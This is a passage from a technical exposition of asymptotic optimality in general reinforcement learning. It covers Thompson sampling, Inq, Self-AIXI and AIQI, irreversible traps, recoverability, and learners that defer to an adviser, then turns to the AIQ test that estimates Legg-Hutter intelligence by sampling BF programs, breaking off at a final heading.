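Each time the sampler draws an environment at the door, it has a 1/3 chance of drawing the good one, in which case it goes through. Until then it gets no evidence about the door, so the probability stays at 1/3, and the chance that it is still outside after ten draws is $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 1.7%. A different prior would change how soon it goes through, but it eventually will as long as the prior gives the good environment positive weight.

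Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean for every countable class of environments and, unlike the weakly optimal learners, without any condition on the discount. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike explains the idea by dividing the sampled environments into three groups. Those in the first have an optimal policy that is also nearly optimal in the true environment, so drawing them does no harm. In the second, expected rewards are too high, so following the group's policies brings disappointing rewards that reduce its weight. In the third, expected rewards are too low, and following the group's policies may never produce evidence against it. But when the learner draws from the first group, its rewards tend to be better than expected under the third, which reduces the third group's weight. Randomness in the rewards can obscure these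 effects, so the proof relies instead on a Bayesian learner's predictions about its own future becoming accurate.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because it commits to one policy for a whole horizon. Suppose that staying put gives a reward of 1/2, and that taking a certain action twice in a row leads to a permanently better place if a passage is open. The passage opens in some unknown cycle or never, so the learner has to keep trying. If the passage is still closed after the first step, the learner would do better to turn back, but it has committed to the second step. With $\gamma = 0.95$, its gap at that moment is at least $(0.95 - 0.95^2)/2 \approx 0.024$, and with probability one this happens infinitely often.

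It remains unclear whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues say it is, as does *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020). But Leike and colleagues proved only that it is optimal in mean and explicitly left weak optimality open. The example with spoiled blocks shows that optimality in mean does not imply weak optimality.

### How Inq becomes strongly optimal

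Cohen and colleagues' learner is called Inq, short for "inquisitive reinforcement learner". It considers "expeditions", plans for the next $m$ cycles that maximize the expected information gain. In every cycle it considers the best expedition of each length $m$ that starts now, and also those that could have started $k$ cycles ago, for each $k < m$. It takes the next action of such an expedition with probability

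$$\rho = \min\left\{ \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, V^{\mathrm{IG}} \right\},$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the expedition's expected information gain and $\eta$ is a constant. Otherwise it acts like AIXI. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. It allows a probability of up to 1/2 for an expedition of one cycle and up to 1/12 for each of the two possible expeditions of two cycles.

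Inq decides again in every cycle whether to continue an expedition. To complete an expedition of two cycles, it has to choose that expedition twice, which has a probability of at most $1/12 \times 1/12 = 1/144$. Deciding again each cycle avoids the difficulty with Thompson sampling. Once exploration has become rare, Inq will probably return to earning reward in the next cycle even if it is halfway through an expedition, so its value stays close to the optimum.

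The proof of strong optimality relies on a bound on how much Inq can expect to learn. Inq gives each environment the prior weight $2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$, rescaled to sum to 1. The small extra $\varepsilon$ makes the entropy of the prior finite, so the total information Inq can expect to gain is also finite. The expected information gain from every expedition must therefore go to zero, and so must the probability of exploring. Once the expected gain is close to zero for every expedition of a given length, Inq predicts the results of every plan of that length almost correctly. Its best plan according to the mixture is then nearly the best plan in the true environment.

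Inq can be strongly optimal, despite the theorem that no policy is, because it makes random choices. Its class includes all of Lattimore and Hutter's deterministic environments, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* stresses that the 2011 results about strong and weak optimality hold only for deterministic policies. A deterministic policy either goes down six times in a row in a given cycle or it doesn't, and if it does, it takes the full loss in value. The value of a randomized policy is an average over what it might do next, so a small chance of six downs lowers its value only slightly.

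Suppose an agent in that environment goes down with probability $1/\ln t$ in cycle $t$, independently of its other choices. Its expected loss per cycle is half this probability, so its gap goes to zero. The probability of six downs in a row is about $1/(\ln t)^6$. At cycle one million, the gap is about 0.036 and the chance of starting such a run is about one in seven million. But the sum of these chances over all cycles is infinite, so with probability one the agent completes infinitely many such runs, and it will find the better reward if six downs in a row unlock it. The same is true for runs of any other fixed length.

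This works only if the horizon is bounded. Cohen and colleagues require that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a fixed number $m$ such that, from any cycle on, the next $m$ cycles carry all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. Geometric discounting meets this condition, but quadratic discounting does not. An agent whose horizon equals its age might need a run of $t$ downs from cycle $t$ on, which would have probability of only about $(1/\ln t)^t$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so the agent would complete only finitely many such runs. Similarly, Inq's predictions become accurate over any fixed number of cycles ahead, but not necessarily over a number that keeps growing. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no learner with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but they leave the question open.

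### Learners that predict themselves

AIXI, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all need to plan far ahead in models of the environment. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own behaviour instead of searching through all possible plans. It uses a mixture $\xi$ of environments and a mixture $\zeta$ of policies, where $\zeta$ predicts Self-AIXI's own actions. In each cycle it takes the action with the highest $Q^\zeta_\xi(h_{<t}, a)$, the expected value of taking action $a$ now and then behaving as $\zeta$ predicts. Each choice improves slightly on the predicted policy, and the predictions then adjust to the improved behaviour.

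Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI reaches the same value as AIXI, but only under further assumptions. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) adds that Self-AIXI must explore enough to learn about its environment. The most questionable assumption concerns courses of action the learner does not take. According to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown that any classes of policies and environments satisfy it.

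Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove this assumption by making Self-AIXI take a random action with a small fixed probability $\tau$. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions, the learner then follows any given plan for $m$ cycles with probability at least $(\tau/|\mathcal{A}|)^m$. Its predictions about its own future must become accurate, and because that future might include any short plan, they must become accurate for all short plans too. Because the learner never stops exploring, Kim and Lee prove a slightly weaker property, strong asymptotic $\varepsilon$-optimality, which requires that with probability 1 the gap eventually stays below any given number greater than $\varepsilon$.

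The learner AIQI does not use a model of the environment. It directly predicts the discounted reward of the next $H$ cycles after each possible action, rounded down to one of $M$ levels. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, or a random action with probability $\tau$. Since this reward only becomes known after $H$ cycles, AIQI uses $N$ separate predictors, each for every $N$-th cycle, so that each one receives the result of its last prediction before making the next.

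The theorem specifies how to choose these numbers. For $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is enough to take one random action in 2,000 cycles on average, use 2,000 reward levels, add up rewards over 149 cycles and maintain 226 predictors. The key step of the proof compares the learner's gap $\Delta$ with its one-step gap $\delta$, the amount it could gain by changing only its next action:

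$$\Delta(h_{<t}) \leq \delta(h_{<t}) + \gamma\, \mathbf{E}\,\Delta(h_{<t+1}).$$

The expectation is taken under a plan constructed in the proof, which AIQI need not follow. Applying the inequality $L$ times gives a sum of one-step gaps plus a remainder of at most $\gamma^L$. The one-step gaps become small because the predictions become accurate, and random exploration ensures that the predictions also become accurate along the constructed plan.

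Both proofs assume a condition that game theorists call a grain of truth. Self-AIXI's mixture of policies must contain Self-AIXI's own policy. Each of AIQI's predictors must give positive weight to the true distribution of AIQI's rewards. That distribution depends on AIQI's actions, and therefore on the predictors themselves. An ordinary class of programs generally cannot contain such a self-referential prediction. Kim and Lee cite a known solution, a reflective oracle, which is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device, and answers at random where any definite answer would contradict itself. Wyeth and colleagues show that such oracles can be limit computable. The diagonal argument still applies, so a computable version of AIQI can't satisfy the condition for all computable environments.

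| Learner | How it explores | Condition on discounting | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's policy | bursts of random actions | geometric | weak, in deterministic environments |
| BayesExp | a whole horizon of seeking information | horizon grows more slowly than age | weak |
| Thompson sampling | follows the best policy for a random draw | none | in mean |
| Inq | may start or abandon an expedition in any cycle | bounded horizon | strong |
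| AIQI | random actions at a fixed rate | geometric, or weights that shrink faster | strong up to $\varepsilon$, given a grain of truth |

AIQI passes a test that AIXI fails, but Kim and Lee prove that when another policy generates the history, AIQI may fail to find the best policy even where AIXI succeeds. This is because AIQI learns how much reward the other policy earns after each action, rather than how much it could earn itself.

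### No deadline and no ranking

None of these guarantees limits how long an agent can take to learn. An agent that acts at random for a billion cycles and then runs Inq is still strongly optimal. In *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues write that an optimal agent can be "arbitrarily lazy", because no finite initial period affects whether it is optimal. They think concrete rates of convergence are probably impossible without further assumptions.

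A learner may need a very long time to match the best policy. Suppose that only a secret sequence of 40 presses on two buttons unlocks a permanent reward. There are about 1.1 trillion such sequences, and each cycle completes at most one new one, so if the sequence is random, any learner is as likely as not to be still locked out after 550 billion cycles. No deadline could hold for all computable environments, because for any proposed deadline, some computable environment swaps the good and bad buttons just after it.

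The test also can't rank two learners that both pass, such as Inq and its lazy version, or two that both fail. A learner that fails may even be a better choice for a long time than one that passes. Leike and colleagues describe a set of environments in which the first button always gives a reward slightly below 1. Suppose there are 100 such environments, and the first button gives 0.99 in each. There are also 100 other buttons, one of which gives 1 while the rest give nothing, and the best button is different in each environment. With equal weights on the environments and $\gamma = 0.95$, a Bayesian learner like AIXI always presses the first button. It loses 0.01 per cycle forever, so it fails every version of the test. Thompson sampling finds the best button and passes, but it first tries about 50 useless ones and loses at least 1 in reward on each, so it needs at least about 5,000 cycles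 to catch up.

A learner that passes the test in mean can still have a high Legg-Hutter score. Leike and colleagues point out that when the class contains the mixture $\xi$, as AIXI's class does, $\xi$ can have a prior weight very close to 1. Thompson sampling then behaves like AIXI most of the time and scores almost as well, but it keeps a small chance of drawing any other environment and exploring accordingly. The reward lost to that exploration is small only on average over the mixture. In a particular environment, the loss may be large and permanent. The learner still passes in that case, because even the best policy could do no better from the same history.

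## Irreversible actions and the assumptions that rule them out

Suppose a learner has two buttons, and its first press permanently fixes its reward at either 1 or 0 per cycle. In environment $\mu_1$, the left button gives 1 and the right gives 0. In environment $\mu_2$, the rewards are swapped. Both environments have short programs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* takes the example from Hutter's 2005 book.

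The learner has received no percepts before its first choice, so it presses left with the same probability $p$ in both environments. Its expected reward frequency is $p$ in $\mu_1$ and $1-p$ in $\mu_2$, which add up to 1. A learner that always presses left gets 1 in $\mu_1$ and 0 in $\mu_2$. One that tosses a coin has an expected frequency of 1/2 in both, although each run gets either 1 or 0. More computing power doesn't help, because there are no data to compute with. If there are $n$ buttons and only one is good, there are $n$ such environments. The expected frequencies again add up to 1, so the learner gets at most $1/n$ in at least one of them.

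The bad button leads into a trap, a situation in which the learner can no longer get the reward it could otherwise have had. Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, identify traps as the difficulty in learning to act, at least for countable classes of environments. A learner that only predicts a sequence does not face this difficulty, because a wrong prediction does not change the rest of the sequence.

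### Measuring the loss

Asymptotic optimality does not reflect this loss, because every policy earns 0 after the learner presses the bad button. From the second cycle on, the gap between the learner and the best policy starting from the learner's own history is therefore 0, and every policy passes even the strong test in both environments. Leike and colleagues warn that the criterion gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps.

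Regret compares the learner with the policy that would have been best from the start:

$$R_m(\pi, \mu) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbf{E}^{\pi'}_\mu\left(\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\right) - \mathbf{E}^{\pi}_\mu\left(\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\right).$$

Rewards are undiscounted, and the best policy may differ for each $m$. Regret is sublinear if $R_m/m$ approaches 0, which means the gap between the learner's expected average reward and the best policy's becomes negligible as $m$ grows. A class of environments is learnable if some learner has sublinear regret in all of them.

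Agent A from the earlier example always earns 0.9 per cycle, while agent B earns 0.2 for 80 cycles and then 1.0. If the best policy earns 1.0 from the start, A's regret after $m$ cycles is $0.1m$, which grows forever, while B's stops growing at 64. The results for the two buttons after 1,000 cycles are as follows.

| First press | Regret in $\mu_1$ | Regret in $\mu_2$ | Gap from cycle 2 on |
|---|---|---|---|
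| Left | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Right | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 500 | 500 | 0 |

The two regrets always add up to $m$, so they cannot both be sublinear. No class that contains both environments is learnable, and the class of all computable environments contains them.

However, regret depends on whether the uncertainty is about which environment the learner faces or comes from chance within the environment. Suppose a single environment tosses a fair coin to decide which button is good. Even the best policy for that environment has an expected reward of only 1/2, so every learner has regret 0. The learner would notice no difference, but its ignorance of which button is good now counts as chance in the environment, which does not add to its regret.

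### A sensible answer that proves fatal

Low regret in one environment may also be luck. In Legg and Hutter's game with the twenty \$10 notes, a player who always answers yes wins 12 notes and is shot in round 13. Answering no only in that round would win 19 notes, so this player's regret is 7 notes. In a harmless version of the game, the same player wins all 20 notes and has zero regret, while a player who answers no only in round 13 has a regret of 1 note.

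After twelve rounds, neither player has any evidence about which version this is. Suppose the harmless and deadly versions are the only possibilities, with the earlier odds of 32 to 1 in favour of the harmless one. Always answering yes then wins $(32 \times 20 + 12)/33 \approx 19.8$ notes on average, compared with 19 for the cautious policy. Always answering yes is therefore the better judgement, even though it has the worse outcome in the deadly game.

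This calculation treats death as the loss of seven notes. In round 13, the odds are 32 to 1 that answering yes gains one note, so the player should answer no if death is worse than losing 32 notes. Whether an answer shows good judgement therefore depends on how we weight the possible environments and how bad we consider the trap. Results that hold in every environment of a class don't depend on either choice, but they require environments where an agent can recover from its mistakes.

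### Episodes and ergodicity

The strongest assumption is that the environment returns to its starting state after a fixed number of cycles, say 100. An agent whose first press is wrong then loses 100 rewards, but it presses the other button in every later episode, so its regret never exceeds 100. This assumption suits a board game that restarts after each loss. It excludes an environment with two rooms where the agent stays in whichever room it last entered, even though it can always walk back.

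Ergodicity admits the two rooms. It requires that in a Markov decision process, some policy leads from any state to any other with probability 1. (Leike describes a stricter notion, under which the agent returns to its starting state whatever its policy. An agent that chose to stay in one room forever would violate it.) For finite ergodic processes, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* cites a regret bound that grows like

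$$d\,S\sqrt{A\,m},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. The diameter $d$ is the average number of cycles needed to get from one state to another, for the pair of states that are furthest apart. With 10 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 5, the expression equals $100\sqrt{m}$, which is 10% of all cycles after a million cycles and 1% after a hundred million. A trap makes the diameter infinite, and the bound no longer says anything.

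Assuming ergodicity rules out the two buttons, but the assumption is risky in the physical world. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* compares it with the assumption that noise is normally distributed. An algorithm that assumes normal noise often does only slightly worse when the noise is different, but one that assumes ergodicity may fail catastrophically when that assumption is false, because it ignores the possibility of catastrophic failure.

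### Value-stability

Returning to every state is more than a learner needs, because only the reward has to recover. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, therefore ask how quickly an agent can get back to the best level of reward. They consider environments where some policy attains a long-run average $V^*$ that no other policy exceeds. Let $r^*_i$ be numbers whose average approaches $V^*$, which we can think of as the expected rewards of an optimal policy. The environment is value-stable if, after every history $h_{<k}$, there is a policy with rewards $r_i$ such that

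$$\mathbf{P}\left(\sum_{i=k}^{k+n} r^*_i - \sum_{i=k}^{k+n} r_i > d(k,\varepsilon) + n\varepsilon \;\middle|\; h_{<k}\right) \leq \varphi(n,\varepsilon).$$

The allowance $d(k,\varepsilon)$ must become negligible compared with $k$, and the probabilities $\varphi(n,\varepsilon)$ must have a finite sum over $n$.

Ryabko and Hutter explain this by comparing two people. One acts badly for $k$ cycles and then learns what the environment is, while the other acts optimally from the start. From then on, the first must be able to keep up with the second, apart from a loss that is small compared with $k$. If $d(k,\varepsilon) = \sqrt{k}$, the further loss allowed after 10,000 bad cycles is about 100 rewards.

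For every countable class of value-stable environments, Ryabko and Hutter construct one policy whose average reward approaches the best possible in each of them, with probability 1. When the environments are deterministic, the policy takes the first one that fits its history as its working hypothesis and earns close to that environment's best average. It then tests environments with a higher best average by trying to earn that average. Each series of tests eventually rules out either the environment being tested or the working hypothesis. Because the policy can recover quickly from mistakes in value-stable environments, it can keep testing without lowering its long-run average.

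The class of value-stable environments is not limited to finite Markov processes. One example uses an infinite row of slot machines numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where the agent can play the current machine, move up one machine, or move down. The environment is value-stable if moving down always takes the agent straight back to machine 0, but it may not be if moving down takes the agent back only one machine at a time. In that second case, if only machine 0 pays, an agent that has moved up 10,000 times needs 10,000 cycles to return, so its further loss is as large as $k$.

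Ryabko and Hutter show that recovery this slow can make learning impossible. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, their example has a plain environment in which action $a$ always gives 1/2 and action $b$ always gives 0. In environment number $s$, action $b$ gives 1 once the agent has used $a$ at least $s$ times and has made a run of $b$'s longer than its total number of $a$'s. A learner that succeeds in all the numbered environments has to keep making such runs for as long as $b$ gives 0. In the plain environment, each of these runs lowers its average reward to 1/4 or less, at most half of what it would get by always choosing $a$. Value-stability is still not strictly necessary for learning, because some policy succeeds in all the numbered environments if the plain one is excluded.

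For environments that do contain traps, Ryabko and Hutter prove a weaker guarantee. They define an environment's worst-case value as the highest average reward still attainable after the most damaging finite history. If a countable class of environments satisfies a matching version of value-stability, a single policy achieves at least the worst-case value in each of them. In the two-button example this value is 0, so the guarantee is trivial. The value would be 0.3 if the bad button gave a reward of 0.3.

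### Recoverability and sublinear regret

Leike and colleagues use a condition based on discounted value. An environment is recoverable if

$$\sup_\pi \left|\, \mathbf{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - \mathbf{E}^{\pi}_\mu V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) \,\right| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

The first term is the value of having followed the optimal policy $\pi^*_\mu$ all along. The second is the value of following some other policy for $t-1$ cycles and only then switching to the optimal one. Even after the worst possible start, the difference must shrink to nothing. (Ryabko and Hutter also use the word "recoverable", but for a different condition about average reward, which the slow row of slot machines meets. It fails the condition here when the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.)

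If the environment is recoverable, every learner that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret. Thompson sampling is such a learner. The discount weights must be positive and never increase, and the horizon must grow more slowly than the agent's age. Asymptotic optimality brings the learner's value close to the best value from its own history, and recoverability brings that close to the best value from the best history. From some cycle $t_0$ on, the learner's discounted shortfall against any rival policy is then below $\varepsilon$. A lemma in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* turns this into a bound on undiscounted regret:

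$$R_m \leq t_0 + \varepsilon\,(m - t_0 + 1) + \frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,H_m(\varepsilon),$$

where $H_m(\varepsilon)$ is the number of cycles after $m$ that carry all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. Take the weights $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, which meet the conditions. With $t_0 = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a million cycles, $H_m(\varepsilon)$ is about 9,200 and the bound is about 20,400, or 2% of the cycles.

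How much the condition excludes also depends on the discount. Suppose that only one of the two rooms gives reward, 1 per cycle, and that walking there from the other takes five unrewarded cycles. With $\gamma = 0.95$, being in the wrong room lowers the value by $1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$ however old the agent is, so the environment isn't recoverable. With the weights above, the horizon grows and the loss shrinks, to about 0.025 at cycle 10,000 and 0.0025 at cycle one million. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that geometric discounting makes their condition very strong, because the environment would have to allow ever faster recovery.

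Recoverability is therefore weaker than ergodicity only if the horizon grows. It is also not simply weaker than value-stability, although it admits some environments that value-stability excludes. For example, an environment may give rewards in alternating runs of 1s and 0s, each run twice as long as the last, regardless of the agent's actions. No policy there has the long-run average reward that value-stability requires, but the environment is recoverable because no action affects later rewards.

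Without recoverability, even a policy with the highest discounted value can have linear regret. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 per cycle for 20 cycles and nothing after that, while another gives 0.4 per cycle forever. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the first has the higher value, 0.64 compared with 0.4. After 1,000 cycles, an agent that takes the first option has a total reward of 20, while the second would have given it 400.

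### Exploring until something breaks

A learner that must succeed in every computable environment has to explore traps too, since any trap might hide a large reward. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove a precise version of this. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, and the value in its actual environment never approaches 1, then for every event, with probability 1 the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. They call the second condition "No Heaven". It allows the maximum reward to occur infinitely often, as long as near-maximal rewards do not fill most of the agent's horizon.

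An event stays accessible if all of the following exist:

- a kind of situation that a program can recognize and that occurs infinitely often,
- a computable plan of some fixed length $k$,
- a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ such that following the plan from any of these situations causes the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$.

The agent has to keep trying the plan indefinitely, for the same reason that AIXI fails when it stops exploring. Some computable environment matches the agent's whole history but gives near-maximal reward forever after one more attempt. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is only 0.7%.

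Cohen, Catt and Hutter leave "destruction" undefined because the theorem covers any event. They call the agent "incapacitated" if its destruction becomes inaccessible, and argue that an advanced agent in the real world could lose every means of destroying itself only by losing much of its ability to act. They concede that "incapacitated" does not fit a chess program, which never had such means. The word also seems too strong for an agent in an environment whose dangers disappear at some point. The theorem puts no limit on how long either outcome takes, so an agent might last for billions of cycles. Still, all known asymptotically optimal agents explore in this way, and according to the paper, its conclusions apply to them even without the No Heaven condition.

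### Accepting the risk under a prior

One response is to give up guarantees for each environment and rank learners by expected reward under a prior. If $\mu_1$ has probability 3/4 and $\mu_2$ has 1/4, pressing left earns 0.75 per cycle on average and pressing right earns 0.25, so the learner that presses left ranks first. With equal probabilities, all learners tie. The ranking depends on the reference machine used to define the prior, and ranking first doesn't guarantee reward in the actual environment, since the learner that presses left earns 0 in $\mu_2$.

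This response does allow a learner to leave a dangerous button alone. Suppose the learner assigns a 5% probability to the button bringing a modest improvement and a 95% probability to it ending all reward. Thompson sampling has a 5% chance of pressing the button at each draw. If the odds stay the same, there is a 64% chance that it will press the button at least once in 20 draws. A learner that maximizes expected reward presses only if the possible gain is more than 19 times the possible loss.

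Vanessa Kosoy, who approaches AI safety through learning theory, finds it unsatisfying to judge agents purely by their average performance. An agent that does well on average across many possible worlds may do badly in ours, and this standard doesn't explain why intelligent beings succeed here. A critic replied that evolution tried many priors and kept those that suited our world. For Kosoy, the question is then why any simple prior suits our world, and the critic agreed that this needs an explanation.

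### Asking someone who knows the traps

Kosoy's own proposal, delegative reinforcement learning, gives the learner an adviser. The learner temporarily hands over control when its hypotheses differ on something important, and it learns from the adviser's behaviour which actions are safe. The adviser must avoid traps and take the best action at least sometimes. Under such assumptions, Kosoy derives regret bounds for classes that contain traps.

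Without an adviser, the learner must press left with the same probability in both environments, so its expected frequencies add up to 1. An adviser who recognizes the good button 90% of the time presses left with probability 0.9 in $\mu_1$ and 0.1 in $\mu_2$. A learner that delegates its first press to this adviser therefore has an expected frequency of 0.9 in both environments.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose a similar agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to 0. This guarantee is modest because it has no value if the mentor takes a disastrous irreversible action. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible actions and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal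 agents.

The adviser may be reliable only when acting alone. If the learner starts building a nuclear reactor, an adviser who doesn't understand reactors may no longer know which actions are safe. Kosoy suggests a shared diary in which the adviser records the reasons for each step. A careful adviser would not build a reactor without an explanation of how it works, so a learner that imitates the adviser would not either. Critics say this amounts to a demand for transparency.

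Assuming an adviser also leaves open how the traps were first discovered. Children can explore freely because their parents know the dangers, and the parents learned from earlier generations, but humanity as a whole had no adviser. Kosoy tentatively suggests that humanity lives in a fairly forgiving environment, where one person or a small group can hardly ruin everything. Human history would then resemble learning in episodes, with each life as one episode.

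In the discussion of Kosoy's proposals, a critic objected that people avoid traps by thinking as well as by learning. The critic argued that nobody could learn to prevent nuclear war by trial and error, and that governments restricted chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, based on scientific understanding. Kosoy answered that governments acted on these gases only after some damage was apparent. She also uses "learning" for any method of acting well in an initially unknown environment, including reasoning.

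That answer settles the use of the word, but the assumptions about recovery still leave out a case the objection raises. They make traps harmless or absent, whereas a person who reasons well can avoid a real trap without ever having tested it. This is possible only if safe experience provides information about the danger. Reasoning cannot help with the two buttons, because the learner has no earlier experience. Given two harmless buttons to try first, wired in the same way, a learner that noticed the connection could earn nearly full reward in both environments, while one that didn't would still be guessing. Kosoy has proposed looking for a class of environments in which what a learner discovers at one stage is enough to avoid the traps of the next. She concedes that this condition may amount to no more than assuming that the environment can be learned.

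## Running the comparison on actual programs

Legg-Hutter intelligence is an infinite sum with weights that no program can compute, but a test can estimate it by sampling, much as a poll estimates the opinions of a country. Fair coin tosses produce a particular program of $\ell$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so drawing programs at random already gives environments with short programs more weight. The tester then runs the agent once in each of $N$ sampled environments and takes a plain average:

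$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat V^\pi_{p_i},$$

where $\hat V^\pi_{p_i}$ is the reward collected in a single run with program $p_i$. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness turned this formula into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

With sampling, the tester does not need to find the shortest program for any environment. The C-test, an older test of sequence prediction, required the tester to calculate complexities, and finding the complexity of a single program of 15 symbols meant running more than two trillion programs. The drawback of sampling is that the tester knows the length of one program for each environment but not the environment's complexity.

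### Drawing environments from a small language

The tester has to choose a reference machine before drawing any programs. Legg and Veness wanted a simple one that made random programs easy to draw. They chose BF, a language by Urban Müller with eight one-character instructions, and added a ninth so that programs could behave randomly.

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `>` and `<` | move one cell right or left on the work tape |
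| `+` and `-` | raise or lower the symbol in the current cell by one |
| `,` | read the next input symbol into the current cell |
| `.` | write the current cell to the output |
| `[` and `]` | repeat the instructions in between while the current cell is not zero |
| `%` | put a random symbol in the current cell |

The program reads the agent's actions, including earlier ones, from an input tape. In each cycle, it first writes a reward symbol, which is rescaled to lie between −100 and +100, and then an observation symbol. The main experiments used five symbols, 0 to 4. If the first input symbol is the latest action and the rewards are evenly spaced, the program `,..` gives a reward of −100 for action 0, −50 for action 1 and so on up to +100 for action 4, and repeats the action as the observation.

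One extra bit at the start of each program determines whether the machine reverses the sign of all rewards. When this bit is set, the program `,..` gives the highest reward for action 0. Every environment therefore has an equally probable counterpart with opposite rewards, so agents that ignore rewards, such as one that acts at random, have an expected score of 0.

Some programs never finish a cycle, so Legg and Veness allowed 1,000 computation steps per cycle and discarded any program that needed more. They also ended the cycle when a program tried to write more than a reward and an observation, which stops many endless loops. About 90% of programs then stayed within the limit. They also removed pointless code such as `+-` and discarded programs that lacked an instruction to read or to write. The time limit narrows the test from all computable environments to fast ones, but raising it had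 no measurable effect on the scores. Whether a program exceeds the limit may depend on the agent's actions. If a program exceeds it with only one of the two agents being compared, the tester should drop that program for both, since otherwise their averages cover different environments.

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) proposed penalizing slow environments gradually, by adding the logarithm of an environment's expected running time to the length of its program. With base-2 logarithms, an environment that needs 1,024 steps counts as 10 bits longer than one that needs a single step, so the tester draws it about a thousandth as often.

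Each run starts with a learner that has no memory of earlier environments, because otherwise its score would depend on the order in which the environments came. Legg and Veness gave all runs in a test the same length and did not discount rewards. Discounting would have let them stop once the remaining rewards carried little weight, but it gives the least weight to late cycles, when the agent has learned the most. Schaul and colleagues suggested excluding the learning period from the score. Their agent decides when to end that period, the environment restarts, and only the average reward from then on counts. Under that rule, the agent that explores for 80 cycles and then earns 1.0 would beat the one that earns 0.9 throughout, provided the time budget allows for the exploration.

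### How many environments a ranking needs

Suppose that rewards are 0 or 1 and that two agents have mean reward frequencies of 0.52 and 0.50 over the whole class. In the least favourable case, each agent is rewarded in every cycle of some environments and in no cycle of the others. Its frequency in a randomly drawn environment is then either 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. If each agent gets its own sample of $N$ environments, the difference between their averages has a standard error of

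$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{N} + \frac{0.25}{N}} \approx \frac{0.71}{\sqrt N}.$$

With 1,000 environments each, the standard error is 0.022, which is more than the difference itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

environments, where $s^2$ is the variance of the difference between one result of each agent. Here $s^2$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.02, so each agent needs about 9,800 environments.

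Testing both agents in the same environments lowers this number. Suppose that both succeed in 47% of environments and both fail in 45%, while only the better agent succeeds in 5% and only the other in 3%. The mean frequencies are still 0.52 and 0.50. But the difference is now zero in 92% of environments, so its variance is only about 0.08, and about 1,560 shared environments are enough. Legg and Veness use this method under its usual name, common random numbers. It relies on the identity

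$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Upsilon' - \hat\Upsilon) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat\Upsilon') + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\Upsilon) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\Upsilon', \hat\Upsilon).$$

The covariance is large when the agents succeed in the same environments, as two versions of one program usually do. Pairing doesn't help when the agents' successes are unrelated.

Longer runs cannot replace more environments. A run of 100,000 cycles reduces the effect of luck within an environment, but that environment is still one sample from the class. A tester who treats the cycles as 100,000 independent results will report error bars that are far too small.

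Legg and Veness used two further techniques. They ran each program twice, once with the sign of the rewards reversed, so that a program with unusually high rewards was balanced by a version with unusually low ones. This helped greatly with the random agent, but the gain was usually less than a factor of 1.5 for the others. They also grouped programs by length and by the instruction patterns they contained, and sampled more often from groups that were both probable and varied in their results. The final average weights each group by its true probability, so the uneven sampling does not bias the score.

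If a group of trivial programs has probability 0.4 and a standard deviation of 5 points, and all other programs have probability 0.6 and a standard deviation of 40, the best way to divide the runs is in the ratio $0.4 \times 5$ to $0.6 \times 40$, which gives the trivial group 1 run in 13. In the actual test, this method reduced the share of programs with at most 10 symbols from almost 40% to 20% for one agent, and made the test about four times as efficient.

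Searching for a learner's best settings inflates its score, and these methods don't correct for that. If 100 settings are equally good and their measured scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest score will be about 0.025 too high on average, which is more than the difference of 0.02 in the example. The tester can avoid this by choosing the settings on one sample of programs and comparing the agents on another. Ranking six agents also involves 15 pairwise comparisons, so if all six are equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level produces 0.75 false differences on average.

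### What the 2011 test found

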